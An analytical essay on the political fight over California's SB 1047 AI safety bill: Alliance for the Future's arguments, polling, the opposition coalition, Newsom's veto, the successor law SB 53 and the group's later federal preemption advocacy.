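*The Past and Future of AI Safety* adds that supporters reacted to the backlash with a "pivot". Chau wrote that SB 1047 had been a bill about slowing research, but that supporters now presented it as an Anthropic-supported bill about bioterrorism.

This is wrong as a claim about the bill. Biological weapons were in the February text, in both the list of hazards and the opening findings, and the same finding appears in a California Legislature print from later in the session. In early June, before most of the backlash Chau describes, *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024) already explained the bill in terms of nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

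Chau had more of a point about the movement, whose stated concerns had changed. Alexander wrote that EA thinkers in 2010 worried about runaway superintelligence, the only risk they could then foresee, and recognised dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism as the technology developed. But most of that change came before SB 1047, and Alexander presented it as learning. Chau suspected that advocates were disguising their real concerns. He cited a remark from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, that many people at other organisations agree with it but offer a "watered-down version" in public. That may well be true of some advocates, but it is less convincing about the campaign for SB 1047, since Alexander still described it after the veto as a bill to reduce the risk of "existential catastrophes".

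### Support from outside effective altruism

Ball wrote that "almost all other relevant parties" outside EA had opposed the bill for months, and Chau reprinted the line. The claim was already false in April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations". By 19 August Calvin had listed as supporters the Service Employees International Union (one of the country's largest unions), the Latino Community Foundation, the AI start-ups Imbue and Notion, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Ball mentioned Hinton and Bengio only as part of "a handful of academics" who lent EA's ideas credibility, while Wiener's office called them the two most cited AI researchers of all time.

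The bill gained more supporters after Ball's article. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, reported that Musk had endorsed the bill, which was likely to cover his company xAI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA later endorsed it too. Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* mentions open letters from Hollywood stars and from more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

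Some of these endorsements were less independent than they looked. Hendrycks advised xAI on safety and had spoken to Musk about the bill days earlier, and Quach reported that Musk had given millions to the Future of Life Institute, an EA-friendly group that backed the bill. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who doubted the bill's value, said of the actors that it had "essentially nothing to do with things they care about". Alexander conceded that the union's letter read like a protest against AI copying its members' voices. Support that comes from a general dislike of AI is weak evidence that the bill is good, but the actors were still outside EA, and Ball's claim depends only on that.

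Ball was right that the opposition extended well beyond the companies to academics and prominent Democrats. It also included people who wanted more regulation. Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research institute, told KQED that lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and too little on discrimination.

### The polls

Ball also scoffed at Wiener's insistence that the vast majority of Californians supported the bill. Several polls tested this claim, nearly all of them from organisations that had taken a side on the bill. Garrison Lovely compared the early ones in The American Prospect. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, ran the most, starting with its *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024). Only Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, produced a result unfavourable to the bill.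 Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports a survey funded by the national affiliate of one of the bill's co-sponsors.

| Date (2024) | Organisation behind the poll | Voters surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAIS Action Fund | California | 77% support |
| July | AI Policy Institute | California | 59% support, 20% oppose |
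| Early August | AI Policy Institute | California | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | California | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | California | 70% support |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | National | 80% support |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | California | 62% support, 25% oppose |

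The wording of the Chamber's question explains the result. The Chamber told people that "small startup companies" could pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats" and that firms might leave California, and it gave no argument for the bill. It told Lovely that the wording came from the bill's penalties, but those penalties could apply only to developers above the $100 million floor, and few people would call such a company small.

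The AI Policy Institute's late August poll question, by contrast, was worded in the bill's favor. It described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if they caused a catastrophe after failing to take precautions, but it mentioned no drawbacks.

The September poll is by far the best of them, because Ball wrote the questions with Daniel Colson, the director of the AI Policy Institute. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full wording. Respondents read that the bill would create a new state board and allow civil suits, that opponents feared it would harm open-source AI and competition, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. Support was 68 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. Wiener exaggerated when he claimed a "vast majority," but he had judged public opinion more accurately than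 Ball had.

The margin narrowed to 48 percent against 33 when the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, including Musk and Hinton for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it. The institute's summary of that question lists neither CAIS nor its donors, so the poll did not test whether AFTF's attack on them would change voters' minds.

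## Allies, the veto and the group's response

Pelosi belonged to a broad opposition in which AFTF was a minor member. AFTF and its leaders signed on to a few joint efforts, but trade associations, investors, academics and members of Congress ran separate campaigns and had much better access to Newsom.

### What AFTF signed

The clearest joint action was an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. It had 228 signatures by mid-September, though at least four people had signed twice. Chau, number 102 on the list, signed as executive director of AFTF. Verdon signed as the head of Extropic, without mentioning his seat on AFTF's board. Other signatories included Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, two partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who signed as a New York University professor.

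The letter was milder than AFTF's own material and did not mention jail or effective altruism. The signatories said the bill would stifle open-source development and small businesses, but that they were "all for thoughtful regulation of AI" that was based on evidence. Chau's message to the governor was also mild. He asked him to protect "open research, open development, and open distribution". A few other signatories came closer to Chau's theory about the bill's backers. One complained of "doomsayers", and another wrote that many supporters saw the bill as a way to slow AI down.

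Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology trade group, also lists AFTF among the bill's opponents on its page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. AFTF appears under "Industry Groups" with Andreessen Horowitz, the trade association TechNet and Context Fund. Under "Issue Experts", the page names Perry Metzger as a computer scientist and Jon Askonas as a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Both sat on AFTF's board, so the page presents a small organisation and two of its leaders as three separate opponents. The list shows that a larger group found AFTF useful to cite, but not that the two groups coordinated.

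AFTF did not sign the coalition letter that the R Street Institute published. The International Center for Law & Economics' copy lists ten signatories, nearly all from free-market or pro-technology policy groups such as the Abundance Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Half of them also signed the open letter to Newsom. AFTF was also not among the eight groups behind a September letter to the governor, which Chamber of Progress announced in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*.

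Otherwise AFTF mostly shared other people's work. Chau's June reading list included critiques from Context Fund, R Street, the Foundation for American Innovation and Answer.AI, a research company co-founded by Jeremy Howard. The group also held events in Washington and San Francisco.

### Shared arguments

Many of AFTF's arguments were common among opponents, which makes it hard to trace any of them to AFTF. For example, Chau's story about an innocent email that becomes part of a cyberattack resembles one by Dean Ball, quoted by Chamber of Progress, in which a hacker has a model write a phishing email to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball's version is better because a wastewater plant is critical infrastructure, and an attack on one might do enough damage for the bill to apply. But he makes the same mistake as Chau about perjury, suggesting that the developer could be investigated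 for it.

AFTF's most dramatic claim, that developers could go to jail, was just as widespread. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a 2025 Transformer article on the successor bill, calls the claim misleading and attributes it to Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and Chamber of Progress. These organisations were richer and better connected than AFTF.

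Chamber of Progress also turned the claim in AFTF's manifesto that AI is a free speech issue into a legal argument. It argued that courts treat computer code as speech, so requiring certification before a developer could write a model would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. No court ruled on this. Another of its arguments was confused. It said the bill favoured large companies by burdening frontier models more than derivative ones, but large companies train most frontier models, and start-ups usually adapt them.

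The opponents contradicted one another on the computing threshold. Chau feared that it would cover more companies every year, while the R Street coalition, writing after legislators had added the $100 million cost floor, feared the reverse. It pointed out that a company could train a covered model and remain regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor that trained an equally large model six months later might spend less than $100 million and escape the law. This would have been unfair, but it would have helped latecomers, including the start-ups that AFTF wanted to protect.

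### Investors, academics and Democrats

Other opponents had connections that AFTF lacked. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had invested in or had close ties to hundreds of start-ups, and could present themselves as the voice of "Little Tech". The California Chamber of Commerce had a long-standing presence in Sacramento, and the Assembly privacy committee had already dropped the limited duty exemption after the Chamber complained.

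The most influential academic critic was probably Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet dataset helped start the modern boom in AI. In an August essay in Fortune, she argued that the bill would penalise developers for misuse they could not control and hurt open-source work and university research. Her case overlapped heavily with AFTF's, but she supported AI regulation in principle. She also had a commercial interest in the debate, since Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs.

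Pelosi (2024) cited Li's warning in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, issued on 16 August. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and said that many members of Congress agreed. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that her involvement was "the biggest surprise" for the bill's supporters. Pelosi is a former Speaker of the House from San Francisco, and her opposition made it much easier for a Democratic governor to veto a Democratic senator's bill.

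Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had written to Wiener earlier that month. Her letter came closest to AFTF's position in its objection to liability for what other people do with open models. Chau quoted that passage in From the New World. But Lofgren also complained that the bill ignored "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and discrimination, which she wanted lawmakers to address. AFTF would have been reluctant to see some of those risks regulated at all. Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California then asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him.

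These opponents mostly accepted that Wiener meant well, while Chau said the bill was designed to harm AI research. Their approach was more useful for persuading Newsom, who had to work with Wiener and the legislature.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom had hinted at his doubts in mid-September at the Dreamforce technology conference in San Francisco, saying that the bill could have a chilling effect, especially on open source, and that he could not address every hypothetical risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that the legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, though that would have been unusual. The final bill had passed the Senate with more than two-thirds of the vote, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that threshold.

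Mowshowitz reprinted the veto message with his own comments in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, on his Substack, thezvi. Newsom first objected to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Chau's complaint was almost the opposite, that the bill would cover too many models. If legislators had taken Newsom's objection literally, they would have written a law that reached smaller developers, which AFTF would have liked even less.

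Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made important decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. AFTF agreed that the law should take uses into account, but it opposed regulating risky uses before anyone is hurt, which Newsom's reasoning would allow. Newsom's objection is a little unfair to SB 1047, whose duties concerned catastrophic harm and would not have required a separate safety case for each trivial use.

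Newsom and AFTF were closer on evidence. Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and AFTF had long said that the bill's backers were reacting to imagined dangers. Both also feared that the bill would harm innovation. According to San Jose Inside's *Newsom Vetoes California’s Bold Bid to Regulate AI*, Newsom warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

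On the main question, however, he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He said that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state should put "proactive guardrails" in place. He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. AFTF could welcome his call for severe consequences for "bad actors", but it wanted them to replace preventive rules, while he wanted both.

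Newsom's veto message does not mention open source, start-ups, perjury or the donors behind CAIS, so a reader would not guess from it what AFTF's campaign had been about. Newsom had raised open source at Dreamforce, however, and may still have cared about it. Mowshowitz thought Newsom had made the bill sound more demanding than it was. He summarised most of its requirements as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it".

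### How Chau and AFTF reacted

Chau responded within days in From the New World. The post quotes one sentence from AFTF's official statement, that even in a divided country people can "put aside partisan politics to grow the pie for everyone". Chau made the same point by listing opponents of the bill from both parties, including Pelosi and the California congressman Jay Obernolte. The rest of the post is less conciliatory. It names three EA donors linked to CAIS: Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

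Chau quoted Newsom selectively. He included the governor's statement that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" but must rest on evidence and science, and left out Newsom's agreement with Wiener and the demand for safety protocols. Even the quoted statement is an odd one for an opponent of AI regulation to celebrate, because in it Newsom accepts that California may act alone. Chau did report that Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that month, so readers could see that the governor was not against regulating AI.

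Most of the post's argument is about derivative models. Chau compared SB 1047 to punishing a carmaker when a customer mounts a machine gun on a car and shoots people. He noted that someone who modifies a model can very cheaply add dangerous or even classified information that the original never contained. This was still a fair criticism of how the final bill treated lightly modified copies, though a developer would have been liable only if it had failed in its own duties. The car comparison is also awkward for Chau, since carmakers must meet safety standards before they sell cars, although those standards are mainly about accidents.

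Other opponents were more careful or more openly triumphant than Alliance for the Future. CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical", and looked ahead to helping write new standards in 2025. The AI researcher Andrew Ng began his newsletter with "We won!" and, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), thanked the "experts, engineers, and activists" who had fought the bill. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

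### Whether AFTF affected the outcome

There is little evidence that AFTF influenced the veto. The case for some influence is that Chau's April thread was early and other critics shared it, so he may have helped to alert people whose later opposition carried much more weight. His warnings about open source also resemble what Newsom said at Dreamforce. But by September LeCun, Li, Lofgren and hundreds of others had made the same point, so Newsom could have heard it elsewhere.

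Li's influence on the veto is much easier to trace than AFTF's. She published her essay, Pelosi cited her ten days later, and Newsom chose her as an adviser when he vetoed the bill. Nothing comparable connects AFTF to the governor's office. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, attributes the opposition to an "intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry", and the Future of Life Institute also blamed company lobbying in its *Statement Veto of SB 1047*. Alexander's short list of opponents consists of tech investors, AI trade groups and Pelosi, and AFTF might just fit the second category. In his post, Chau did not claim credit for the veto but pointed to politicians, academics and start-up founders.

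The amendments are also weak evidence of AFTF's influence. Legislators removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, which AFTF had attacked, but larger opponents had attacked them too. AFTF probably helped spread the case against the bill, but the governor would probably have vetoed it anyway.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop guardrails for AI. Li led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. According to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*, the group reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, reflected many of its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

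| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that have over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it and publish it, with redactions allowed |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
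| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, sooner if lives are in imminent danger |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10 percent, then 30 percent, of training compute cost | Up to $1 million per violation |

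Senator Scott Wiener's office emphasised that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI. The bill did protect employees who reported serious risks. Mowshowitz's summary of SB 1047 fits SB 53 better, since SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

SB 53 addressed several of AFTF's objections. Developers were no longer responsible for modified copies in the way Chau had criticised, and small companies were very unlikely to face the main duties. But the law still regulated developers before anyone had misused their models, which conflicted with AFTF's basic principle. Transformer reported that industry opponents had moved on to complaints about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

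New York added to that patchwork in 2025 by passing its own AI safety law. In 2026, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Illinois became the first state to require third-party safety audits, a requirement in SB 1047 that SB 53 had dropped.

### AFTF after the campaign

AFTF turned to Washington, and in its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), a submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, it called "permissionless" AI development key to the country's economy and security. Its main cause became federal preemption, meaning a national law that would override state laws on AI. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI laws, and Metzger asked the Senate to keep it in *Alliance for the Future Urges Inclusion of AI Preemption in Reconciliation Bill*. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. AFTF called this "a serious loss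 for American innovation" in *After Reconciliation*.

The group continued its advocacy in October, when it asked the White House science office for a single set of federal rules and faster permits for data centres. It later joined other organisations in a letter led by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* describes the proposed preemption as targeted and temporary, and concedes that states had a "legitimate interest" in responding to new technology. The group has since praised President Trump's national AI framework, which also favours one national policy.

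Alliance for the Future's team page lists no successor to Chau as executive director. The group's tone has softened since he ran it. In 2024 it accused California of criminalising "thoughtcrime", but an essay now on its home page says that fears about lost jobs and human dignity "deserve to be taken seriously".
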